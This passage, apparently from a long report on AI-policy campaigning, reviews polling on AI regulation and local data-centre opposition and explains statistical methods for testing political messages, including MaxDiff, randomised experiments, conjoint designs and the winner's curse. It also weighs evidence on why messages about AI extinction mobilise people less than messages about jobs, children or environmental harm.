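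Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made a broader and more disputed claim about influence in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in national policy between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether the government made each change within four years. They compared these outcomes with the preferences of middle-income people, high-income people, and interest groups. Once they allowed for the preferences of high-income people and interest groups, the preferences of middle-income people had almost no effect on the outcomes.

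The main objection is that the rich and the middle usually agree, which makes it hard to separate their influence. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that Gilens and Page's statistical model also tends to underestimate the influence of the middle group. Gilens replies to such critics that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too don't have influence, and will find this out when the two groups disagree.

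A campaign mostly wants to know whether a popular policy will pass. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compared public opinion with the law on 39 state policies. State law matched majority opinion only about half the time, and salience was among the factors that most improved the match. A poll showing 70% support for an AI rule that few people are paying attention to is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will become law.

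### When the parties take sides

A campaign might decide to make its favourite AI policy more salient, but doing so can change public opinion of the policy through cue-taking, in which people adopt the position of a party or politician they trust instead of working out their own. Gabriel Lenz, in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), used repeated surveys of the same people to see what happened when campaigns made an issue prominent. Voters seldom switched to the candidate who agreed with them. More often, they changed their opinion to match the candidate they already liked, as happened in 2000 with George W. Bush's proposal to let people invest part of their Social Security taxes.

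In experiments on health policy published in 2011, John Bullock found that when people received a detailed description of a policy, its content influenced them at least as much as their party's position did. But most voters never read a detailed description of an AI bill.

Voters also have few party cues to follow on AI yet. In Daniller and colleagues' July survey, 51% of Americans said they agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 22% agreed with the Democrats and 23% with the Republicans. On each of the other eleven subjects in the survey, at most 33% agreed with neither party.

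Hall observes that voters in both parties support AI regulation when the questions are broad, but a partisan gap appears as the questions get more specific, with Democrats wanting more intervention in the economy. He expects more polarisation once politicians start arguing about particular policies. In Fox's May poll, for example, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put the public interest before innovation. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred that it act alone.

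Specific questions don't always divide the parties more than broad ones. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 22 points on a very broad question. The gap was 15 points on the much more specific question of new data centres in their own area. Specific questions probably divide people most when they involve issues the parties already fight about, such as taxes or international agreements.

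### Data centres

An AI issue can gain political force without the public changing its mind about AI, as happened with data centres. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026, while support fell from 21% to 14%. Over the same months, the share who wanted more regulation of AI stayed at about 68%, and expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed.

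Other pollsters found the same trend. In Quinnipiac's polls, opposition to a local AI data centre rose from 65% in March to 72% in September. TechRadar (2026) reported that opposition had reached 75% by August in a Heatmap Pro poll of registered voters. Only 4% in that poll strongly supported a local project, down from 13% a year earlier.

In October, Gallup directly measured salience, which is not quite the same as strong opposition. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) put the economy, health care and the Iran war at the top of voters' priorities. Data-centre construction was extremely important to 30% of registered voters, compared with 47% for Iran. That is a lot for a subject that had barely featured in earlier elections, although Gallup prompted respondents with the issue.

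The local drawbacks of data centers are easy to understand. In March, Quinnipiac asked opponents of data centers about three possible reasons, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, according to Quorum Report's *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers* (2026). Distrust of AI itself was not an option. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac's business school told reporters that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". Opponents of a planned data center can also attend council meetings and try to block its permit.

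In *Texans' Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI*, Henson (2026) thinks local effects explain only part of the opposition to data centres. In the Texas poll he describes, 56% opposed a data centre in their community and 29% supported one, and the groups most opposed were also the most pessimistic about AI. Even in cities, where people are less likely to live near a large project, opponents outnumbered supporters by 45% to 36%. But the poll didn't ask people for their reasons.

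Annenberg's results suggest that he is at most half right. People who used AI heavily were much less likely than non-users to expect it to harm the country (29% against 54%), but almost as likely to oppose a local data centre (60% against 64%). Views of AI stayed flat while opposition jumped, so growing dislike of AI can't easily explain the jump, though existing dislike could help explain why opposition was already high. The *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a YouGov poll of likely voters taken a week before the midterms, found that 52% thought new data centres were bad for the country as a whole and 26% thought they were good. So the objection goes beyond people's own neighbourhoods, though it is weaker at the national level.

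The gap between young and old runs in opposite directions on AI regulation and data centres, which is another reason not to treat data centres as a stand-in for AI policy. In Fox's poll, 69% of voters under 30 called AI regulation urgent, the lowest share of any age group, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. In Annenberg's survey, adults under 30 were the most opposed to local data centres, at 70%, and those 65 and over were the least opposed, at 57%. A campaign trying to reach young voters would choose a different issue depending on which poll it used.

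Politicians reacted to data centres much faster than to general worry about AI. In Pennsylvania, 56% of voters approved of Governor Josh Shapiro in July, but only 24% approved of how he was handling data centres. In August, he announced what he called the strictest guardrails in the country. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he and his Republican opponent had each run adverts attacking the other's past support for data centres. New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres.

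The share of voters who want to stop construction depends on which other options a poll offers. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), from ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, offered a middle position. Of the registered voters in its July poll, 42% said data centres bring benefits but need stronger rules, 29% wanted communities to limit construction, and 14% wanted communities to support it. The group's headline figure of 71% for "stronger rules or limits" combines people who would accept a well-regulated data centre with people who would rather not have one.

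Salience can outweigh support, as it did in Oregon. A July poll of 600 voters there, described in VanderHart (2026), *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests*, found that 89% wanted safety tests and state monitoring for the most powerful AI models, while 66% wanted a temporary block on new AI data centres. A campaign that ranked the two by support would choose the safety tests. But data centres featured heavily in a primary in which a sitting state senator lost, and four state lawmakers and two candidates then called for a three-year moratorium. Even so, the governor's advisory committee did not appear to be considering a ban, and its co-chair said its task was to decide how development could continue responsibly.

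## Running a message test and reading its results

A campaign that has settled on a few policies still has to decide what to say about them. Pollsters mainly use three designs to compare messages, and each answers a different question:

| Design | What respondents do | What the pollster learns |
|---|---|---|
| MaxDiff | Pick the most and least compelling message from small sets | Which messages appeal most, compared with the others on the list |
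| In-survey randomised experiment | See one message, or none, then answer questions | How far the message changes answers a few minutes later |
| Conjoint experiment | Choose between packages whose features vary at random | Which features people favour when they can't have everything |

### Picking the best and the worst

In MaxDiff, respondents repeatedly pick the best and worst item from small sets, usually of four or five. The simplest score for a message is:

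score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

If a message appears 400 times, and people pick it as best 140 times and as worst 60 times, its score is (140 − 60)/400, or 0.2. Scores run from −1 to 1, and random picking would give every message a score of about zero.

Suppose someone looking at messages A, B, C and D picks A as best and D as worst. From those two picks, the pollster learns that the person prefers A to the other three and prefers both B and C to D. The only unknown is whether they prefer B to C.

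The rankings are also more consistent than those from rating scales. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had people use both methods to judge how positive 3,207 English words and short phrases were. They split each set of judgements randomly in half and compared the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for a nine-point scale. For awkward positive phrases such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 and 0.17 respectively. Policy messages are more complicated still, so the advantage may carry over to them, but consistent rankings don't show that a test measured the right thing.

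*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used MaxDiff to test 18 messages about AI's harms on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. Messages about jobs did best and messages about extinction did worst. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, but the messages people find most compelling may not be the ones that make them act.

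Someone who already supports a job guarantee may pick the message about jobs every time without changing their mind. A message that wins over opponents might bore supporters and get a middling score. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that making people view a message more favourably doesn't necessarily change their attitudes, and used randomised tests for this reason.

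MaxDiff scores are also relative. Every set produces one best and one worst, so if all messages appear equally often, their scores add up to zero. Some would score above zero even if all 18 put voters off. *Sparse, Express, Bandit, Relevant Items, Tournament, Augmented, and Anchored MaxDiff* (Orme, 2019) describes a remedy called anchoring, in which the pollster also asks whether particular items are good or important in their own right.

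More elaborate statistics predict choices only slightly better than a simple count. In *MaxDiff Analysis* (Orme, 2009), the count correctly predicted 63.0% of choices the analyst had held back, compared with 64.2% for the standard statistical model and 20% for guessing.

### Comparing people who saw the message with people who didn't

To measure persuasion, a pollster needs a control group. A computer randomly assigns each respondent to see a message or to see something irrelevant, such as a road-safety film. Everybody then answers the same question. Because only chance decided who saw what, the groups should otherwise be alike on average, and the difference between their answers is an estimate of the message's effect:

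effect = mean of message group − mean of control group

standard error = √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the answers in each group, *n* is the number of people in each group, and the standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.

Suppose 54% of 1,000 people who saw an advert support safety tests for AI models, and 50% of 1,000 people in the control group do. The estimated effect is 4 percentage points. For a yes-or-no question, *s*² is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share saying yes, so the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46/1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 2.2 points. The true effect could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to a little over 8 points.

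Halving the standard error takes four times as many people. The Center for American Progress found a gap of 0.7 points between its best and worst pitches on electricity rates. If the outcome were a yes-or-no answer, it would take about 40,000 people per pitch to distinguish a gap this small from chance.

Pollsters can reduce that number by asking people their views at the start of the survey and adjusting for their answers. If those answers correlate at 0.8 with the later ones, the standard error falls by 40% and about 14,000 people per pitch would be enough. That is still far more than most campaigns recruit.

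The comparison is unreliable if more people quit the survey after one message than after another. For instance, the people who stay to answer after a frightening video about AI may be the ones who were already worried. Pollsters should therefore report how many people in each group quit.

### Choosing between packages

Neither of these designs shows what people would give up to get a policy. A conjoint experiment comes closer by making respondents choose between packages with randomly varied features.

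Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

- **Aim:** people's safety or technological innovation.
- **Author:** governments or technology companies.
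- **Level:** national or international.

A respondent might have to choose between safety rules written by companies and innovation rules written by governments. The usual score for a feature is its marginal mean:

marginal mean = packages with the feature that people chose / packages with the feature that people saw

The marginal means of safety and innovation differed by 12 points, which puts them at about 56% and 44%. People also favoured governments over companies and international rules over national ones, but only by about 3 points each. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

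Safety's lead was larger than 12 points when the two proposals had different aims. In about three pairs out of seven, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. Safety won 56% overall, so it must have won about 60% of the pairs in which the aims differed.

That still doesn't mean 60% of people prefer safety. Suppose 40% of people always choose safety, while the other 60% slightly prefer innovation but care more about who writes the rules and at what level. When two proposals have different aims, the second group would pick the safety proposal 37.5% of the time, because it often has an author or level they like better. Safety would then win 62.5% of these pairs (40% + 0.6 × 37.5%), even though most people would choose innovation if everything else were equal.

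This probably isn't what happened, at least in the United States. When Fox News asked voters there to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, 80% chose protecting the public. The researchers could check, because about 18,000 of their pairs should have differed only in aim.

Some people also chose carelessly. Respondents picked the first proposal 55.8% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal nearly as much as safety did. This did not bias the results, because each feature appeared in the first proposal about as often as in the second. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them made the preferences slightly stronger, if anything.

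The order of the topics is a bigger concern. The preference for government rules was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third topics people saw than in the first. Since it averaged only about 3 points overall, it must have been small or absent in the first topic. A campaign shouldn't build a platform on a preference that appears only after people have answered several similar questions.

Lundgren and Tallberg acknowledge that their design simplifies the choice. "Strengthening people's safety against AI harms" could describe many different policies, and respondents gave up nothing by choosing it. A pollster testing a real bill could instead vary specific provisions, such as independent audits or the size of fines, and include a monthly cost to households. If adding audits made people 6 points more likely to choose a bill, and adding $10 a month made them 12 points less likely, the audits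 would be worth roughly $5 a month to respondents.

### Why the winning message disappoints

A campaign that tests several messages will usually pick the one with the highest score. That score usually overstates the message's true effect, because random error in the test probably helped put it on top. This bias, which affects the best result from any large set of noisy tests, is called the *winner's curse*.

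Suppose a campaign tests 20 messages whose true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 point. Each effect has a standard error of 2 points, which would take about 1,250 people per message and 1,250 in a separate control group for each. (Sharing one control group would be cheaper, but it would make the errors related and the arithmetic messier.) The estimates vary because of both real differences and luck:

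standard deviation of the estimates = √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 points

If the estimates follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. So the best message will appear to move opinion by 1.87 × 2.24, or about 4.2 points. But real differences account for only a fifth of the variance in the estimates, so the campaign should expect only a fifth of that effect to be real:

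expected true effect = 4.2 × 1²/(1² + 2²) ≈ 0.8 points

Statisticians call this correction shrinkage because it shrinks the estimate towards the average. If the messages had a true average effect of 2 points instead of zero, the winner would appear to gain 6.2 points but really gain about 2.8.

Larger samples reduce the exaggeration and find better messages, but they quickly become expensive:

| Standard error | People per message, with its control group | Apparent effect of the best of 20 | Expected true effect |
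|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,500 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 point | 10,000 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 points | 40,000 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Testing fewer messages is often better. With 50,000 people in total, a campaign could test 20 messages, as above, or five messages with 10,000 people each. The winner's expected true effect is about 0.8 points in both cases. But the winner would appear to gain 1.6 points in the test of five and 4.2 points in the test of 20, so the campaign would be much less likely to be misled if it tested five.

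If the campaign spread the same 50,000 people over 200 messages, the top-scoring message would appear to gain about 18 points but would really gain about 0.4. Testing this many is tempting now that language models can write messages almost for free.

The remedy is to retest the winner on a new sample. Luck is then as likely to push its score down as up, so the second result would average 0.8 across many retests. The first result is inflated and should not be averaged in. A retest of the same size could show that 4.2 was probably too high, but not that the message works. Distinguishing 0.8 from zero would require a standard error of about 0.4, which takes 25 times as many people. A campaign could also retest its top five messages and choose again, although the new winner's score would be slightly inflated too.

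*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes how public-health researchers retested a promising message early in the COVID-19 pandemic. About two weeks after the first test, under nearly identical conditions, the message no longer did significantly better than the control. The researchers thought the earlier result might have been a false positive, but they couldn't rule out that Americans' views of the pandemic had hardened in the meantime.

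If the campaign has to choose one message and all were tested on samples of the same size, the top scorer is still the best choice. But a campaign that trusts the size of the lead might drop a policy because its message scored 3 points below the winner, when most of that gap was luck.

Issue polls suffer much less from the winner's curse, because support varies widely from policy to policy. If true support across a list had a standard deviation of 10 points and each estimate had a standard error of 2 points, about 96% of the variance in the estimates would reflect real differences in support. So a campaign can trust a ranking of policies by support much more than a ranking of messages, provided the questions were fair.

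### What campaigns' own experiments show

Whether testing is worth the money depends on how much messages differ in their effects. The best evidence comes from the archive of Swayable, a company that tests adverts for campaigns. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 of its randomised experiments, covering 617 video adverts that supported Democratic candidates or attacked Republican ones. They had every experiment that met their criteria, so campaigns could not withhold poor results. Control groups watched public service announcements on topics such as texting while driving.

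The researchers estimated the average effect on people's likelihood of voting for the candidate, on a 100-point scale. They also separated real differences between adverts from sampling error:

| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, president | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

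The article gave the 2018 standard deviation as 1.5 points, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4.

These differences are small, but the standard deviation is roughly half the average effect, so an advert that is 50% better than average isn't unusual. In a campaign that buys millions of views, that could add a lot of votes. But a standard deviation of 0.5 points makes the winner's curse worse than in the example. With a standard error of 2 points, the best of 20 adverts would appear to beat the average by 3.9 points but would actually beat it by about 0.2.

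The team then looked for rules that would make testing unnecessary. Research assistants rated the adverts on features such as tone, emotion, speaker and use of facts. Of 39 comparisons across elections between these features and how well an advert worked, only one gave a consistent result. In both sets of 2020 races, "pushier" adverts improved people's opinion of the candidate, but not their likelihood of voting for the candidate.

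In simulations, the researchers found that campaigns with media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million should spend roughly 10–13% of them on experiments. Richer campaigns benefited more because they could test more and show the winning advert to more people. Swayable sells such tests and its chief executive co-wrote the study, so the company stands to gain from that advice. But the data are public, and the corrections came from reanalysing them.

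A bigger worry is that in most of the surveys, Swayable did not record who saw an advert and then quit. Its engineers could reconstruct who had started 22 of the 2020 studies. In those, only about 4% dropped out after seeing a video, and the advert significantly affected the dropout rate in just one study.

The alternative to testing is to trust professional judgement. The largest study of that judgement, *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024), compared the measured effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues with predictions from 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public. Both groups did barely better than chance. Once the researchers adjusted for the public's tendency to expect large effects, the practitioners were not meaningfully better than the public, and neither experience nor expertise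 on the issue helped much.

Some of this may reflect noise in the measured effects, which nobody can predict, because the experiment had about 390 observations per message. Experts did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did. But that study had far fewer messages, and every group overestimated the effects. So a campaign shouldn't overrule a large experiment on a consultant's instinct, though it has less reason to prefer a small experiment to the consultant.

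### From the survey to the campaign

Effects in surveys are much larger than effects in real life. The errata to Hewitt and colleagues' study put the ratio at about 100 to 1 for the 2020 races below the presidency, so an advert that gains 1.5 points in a survey might gain 0.015 points on air, or 15 votes for every 100,000 viewers. The ratio is only a rough guide because it relies on an outside estimate that television adverts cost about $200 per vote gained.

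Part of the gap comes from decay. Most message tests measure opinion within minutes of showing the message, and people forget. Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign let the political scientist Alan Gerber and colleagues randomise when and where its television adverts ran. The adverts had a large effect at first, but most of it had gone a week or so later. If a message gains 2 points and its effect halves every two weeks, only 0.06 points will remain after ten weeks. A pollster can measure decay by interviewing the message and control groups again a few weeks later, and should prefer the message that still has an effect then.

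Respondents also have to watch the message to finish the survey, while people at home can skip it, so the survey can favour an advert that few people would choose to watch. For example, an advert that gains 2 points among people who finish it gains 0.2 points overall if 10% of its audience finish it. One that gains 1 point gains 0.3 overall if 30% finish it. An online platform's records of how many people finish each video would help a campaign correct for this.

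Personal contact also has trouble reaching people outside a survey. Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 experiments with real campaigns in *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* and found that contacting voters in general elections almost always fails to persuade meaningful numbers of them. Most voters in those elections already have a party to guide them. Messages about an unfamiliar AI policy might do better, at least until the parties take sides.

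Message tests also rarely include the replies that opponents will make. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of experiments, found that evidence of a policy's failure lowers support about as much as evidence of its success raises it. The studies it covered could not show what happens when people hear competing messages in real life.

A pollster can at least test how a message does against the opponents' best reply. If the message supports AI safety tests, the reply might be that the tests won't catch dangerous models or that foreign companies will ignore them. One group sees the message, another sees the reply, a third sees both and a fourth sees neither. The campaign should choose the message that does best among people who saw both, even if another does better alone. The reply should be as well made as the campaign's advert, or the results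 will overstate how well the message works.

Results may not carry over to a new election either. In Hewitt and colleagues' archive, features that predicted success in 2018 often failed to do so in 2020. But when they reanalysed tests of policy adverts that other researchers had repeated after six months, the adverts that did better the first time tended to do better the second time. Opinion on AI may be less stable than opinion on most subjects, as the jump in opposition to data centres suggests. Reusing a message from the 2026 midterms in 2028 without testing it again would be risky.

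Surveys may predict which messages will work best in practice better than they predict how large the effects will be. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This is decent support for using surveys to choose between messages. But Hewitt and colleagues had to assume that, outside a survey, the differences between adverts shrink in proportion to their average effect, and they knew of no direct test of that assumption.

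### Testing a message or testing a policy

A randomised experiment on a policy advert measures the combined effect of the policy, speaker, pictures, opening line and tone of voice. A test of Blue Rose Research's "American Stability Plan" advert therefore could not isolate the effect of its job guarantee.

To isolate the policy, the pollster has to vary it while keeping the rest of the message the same. Suppose random groups see an advert with either a neutral or an alarming opening, and with or without a job guarantee. Compared with a control group, the four versions have these effects:

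| | No job guarantee | Job guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral opening** | 0 points | 1 point |
| **Alarming opening** | 3 points | 4 points |

The job guarantee adds 1 point whichever opening people see, and the alarming opening adds 3. A campaign that tested only the full advert would see a gain of 4 points and might credit the guarantee for all of it. Averaging the guarantee's effect across the two openings uses all four groups, so the pollster can measure it as precisely as if everyone had taken part in a simple test of the guarantee.

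A single message is also a poor basis for rejecting a policy, because the message may be badly written. Suppose two policies are equally persuasive on average, but the effects of individual messages for each policy have a standard deviation of 1 point. If a campaign tests one message for each, the two messages' true effects will typically differ by about 1.4 points, and surveying more people won't reduce that difference. With ten messages for each policy, the averages will typically differ by about 0.45 points. So the pollster needs more messages per policy as well as more respondents.

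Even an average over many adverts can mislead if different people wrote them. Swayable's *Six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026* gives average scores by issue for adverts tested in 2025, but warns that these scores mostly reflect the quality of the messages campaigns happened to test. The top 10% of adverts could persuade people whatever the issue. Semafor's *New study shoots down popular Democratic theories* reported a similar finding from Swayable's archive, that "issue choice was not a reliable predictor of what ads persuade voters". These findings count against popularism because they suggest that campaigns may gain less from switching to a popular issue than from making a better advert about their current one. But nobody assigned issues to adverts at random, and campaigns may have avoided the issues that would have done worst.

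If a test scores messages only by votes for a candidate, a message can score well because it attacks the opponent effectively, so a campaign choosing which policy to propose should also ask respondents whether they support the policy. The campaign should have supporters of each policy write several of its messages, because a consultant who expects a policy to fail is unlikely to write the best advert for it.

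## What message tests find about catastrophic AI risk

Trippenbach and colleagues used a MaxDiff test to rank 18 messages about AI's harms, and they expected the ones about human extinction to lose. Before giving any results, they spend much of their paper arguing that extinction is the wrong subject for reaching the public. They do treat extinction as a real possibility, and two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI safeguards. But because they expected the extinction messages to fail, they may not have tested the best ones. A British trial by Social Change Lab later also put extinction last, which makes bad writing a less likely explanation for their low ranking.

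### The American test

The survey ran on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each of six themes had three messages of similar length:

| Theme | How its three messages did |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Best on average |
| Children | Also very well, and more consistently than any other theme |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Moderately well |
| Inequality | More often picked as worst than best |
| Mental health | More often picked as worst than best, largely because of one message |
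| Existential risk | Worst on average |

Existential risk, here mainly the danger that AI wipes out humanity, ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Messages about an attack with weapons of mass destruction, a standard example of a catastrophe that AI might help to cause, beat those about inequality and mental health, so these results don't show that people ignore catastrophic risk in general. The messages about an attack did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The researchers suspect that current worries about global security raised the scores. Even so, a campaign for safety tests could reasonably talk about biological weapons and leave out human extinction, as the co-written poll question on SB 1047 did.

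Three messages per theme is too few to conclude much about any theme. Mental health ranked much lower because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average score would have been zero, the middle of the scale.

Suppose all six themes were equally good, but individual messages varied around the same average with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of three messages would then have a standard deviation of 1/√3, or about 0.58 points. The highest of six such averages is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the lowest:

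expected gap between best and worst theme ≈ 2.5 × 0.58 ≈ 1.5 points

So one theme would look much worse than another by chance, and surveying more people wouldn't help. Extinction did badly in many demographic groups, but that isn't very reassuring either, because every group judged the same three messages.

The test also didn't measure whether people would act, and the researchers' focus groups suggest that concern may not lead to political action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

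People can also find a message compelling without supporting a particular policy. Someone who picks a warning about job losses might want safety tests, retraining or no action from the government.

### The British trial

Social Change Lab's randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, from March 2026, came closer to measuring action. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. Participants could sign a real petition for AI regulation, and over a quarter did. Social Change Lab registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

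The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* uses the trial to argue against leading with extinction. It gives the trial's scores on a mobilisation index as 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction.

An index like this can make small differences look huge. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that Social Change Lab scaled every harm against the best one. Suppose these were the shares of people who signed a petition:

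| What people read about | Signed | Gain over reading nothing | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | – | – |
| Environmental harm | 32% | 7 points | 100 |
| Job losses | 29% | 4 points | 57 |
| Extinction | 26% | 1 point | 14 |

These invented figures produce almost the same scores as the trial, yet the environment message beats the extinction message by only 6 percentage points and the jobs message by only 3. Social Change Lab planned eight experimental conditions in its Manifund proposal. If the trial had eight equal groups, each would have had about 430 people, and the standard error of a difference between two groups would be about 3 points. The extinction message would then probably be worse than the environment message, but the gap between the environment and jobs messages could easily be luck. The real gaps may be larger than in this example, and a scale of willingness to act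 would be more precise than a yes-or-no petition. A campaign should still ask for the percentages behind the index before it drops a message.

The British and American results on jobs seem to conflict, but this is partly because the tests covered different themes. The American test had no environmental theme, so jobs couldn't rank below one. People who feel responsible for retraining themselves may also find a warning about jobs compelling without wanting to join a campaign. Extinction ranked last in both tests despite differences in country, materials and measures, so that finding is more reliable than the top result in either test.

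There is some evidence that messages about the environment would do well in the United States too. In the American experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, negative messages about AI's effects on the environment raised support for regulation, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. But Brodeur and colleagues didn't compare these messages with ones about jobs or extinction.

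The harm that worries people most may not be the one they act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reported that Social Change Lab had found that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, and concluded that warfare was therefore the most likely to prompt protests. If this was the same trial, the conclusion was wrong, because environmental harm ranked first for mobilisation. Even if the newsletter was describing a different study, ranking harms by concern is a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

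Timing probably also affected the results. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had caused a scandal by producing sexualised images of real people, including children. In the week when that story was most prominent, participants expressed much more anger about child safety in their written answers.

Social Change Lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. It had expected anger to matter, and had called it the most obvious ingredient of a movement in an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025). But the trial randomised only what people read, so people who already disliked AI may have been both angrier and readier to sign. In that case, making other people angry wouldn't necessarily get them to act.

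### Extinction headlines and vivid stories

Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophic risks without lowering concern about immediate harms, which was much higher to begin with.

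So messages about extinction can change what people worry about, even if they are poor at getting people to act. The experiments are also good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's harms. But a campaign has a limited budget, so the experiments don't settle what it should put in its adverts.

Campaigners often try to make a danger vivid by telling the story of one victim. The best-known evidence for this approach is a 2007 experiment on charitable giving by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic. They paid people $5 to fill in a survey and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about a seven-year-old girl called Rokia gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. But Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people in 2023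 and found no such effect.

Trippenbach and colleagues see something similar in the public response to the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news of AI-related suicides became prominent in late August 2025. This suggests that a real victim can get people's attention, although searching for regulation isn't the same as supporting it, and they acknowledge that search data are volatile. In their own test, the message about the therapist did badly even though it was a vivid first-person story, so perhaps a real victim matters more than a personal story.

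A message about extinction can't yet include a victim of this kind. A message about AI-assisted attacks could at least refer to real events, such as the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, and explain how AI might make another one easier.

### Why extinction messages do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction messages. They acknowledge that they inferred these from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations hold for AI.

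One explanation is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, such reminders cause anxiety, and people protect themselves by dismissing the message or holding more firmly to their existing beliefs. If this were the main problem, messages about weapons of mass destruction should also have done very badly. The theory itself is also in doubt. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated one of its classic experiments at many laboratories and found little evidence of the effect.

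People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Underestimating such growth could make it hard to believe that self-improving AI systems might quickly become dangerous. But if this were the main problem, people should put the chance of extinction very low, and the American survey that Elsey and Moss's organisation ran earlier found a median estimate of around 15%. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to compare messages that depend on rapid growth with messages that don't.

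The results best fit the explanation that people engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, such as jobs and children, than with an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. But respondents aged 65 and over with adult children reacted most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, even though most people that age have retired. They may have been thinking of their grandchildren, but if people can relate to a threat to anyone they love, it is hard to say why they would relate less to a disaster that would kill everyone they love.

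*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is hard to reconcile with this account. Trippenbach and colleagues say it succeeded in mobilising the public, and argue that nuclear war was not remote to its audience because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. But more than half of Americans in 1983 were born after that war. And if people shut out reminders of death, a film showing American cities being destroyed should have put them off, however familiar the danger was.

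A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe AI will cause human extinction. In a reply to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, one reader refused to join a movement focused only on extinction, because "the arguments for it are wrong" and such a movement would help AI companies with their marketing. The reader would join one about harms that are already visible. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite research finding that both experts and the public consider catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. The 15% median doesn't rule this out, because the most common answer in that survey was about 1%.

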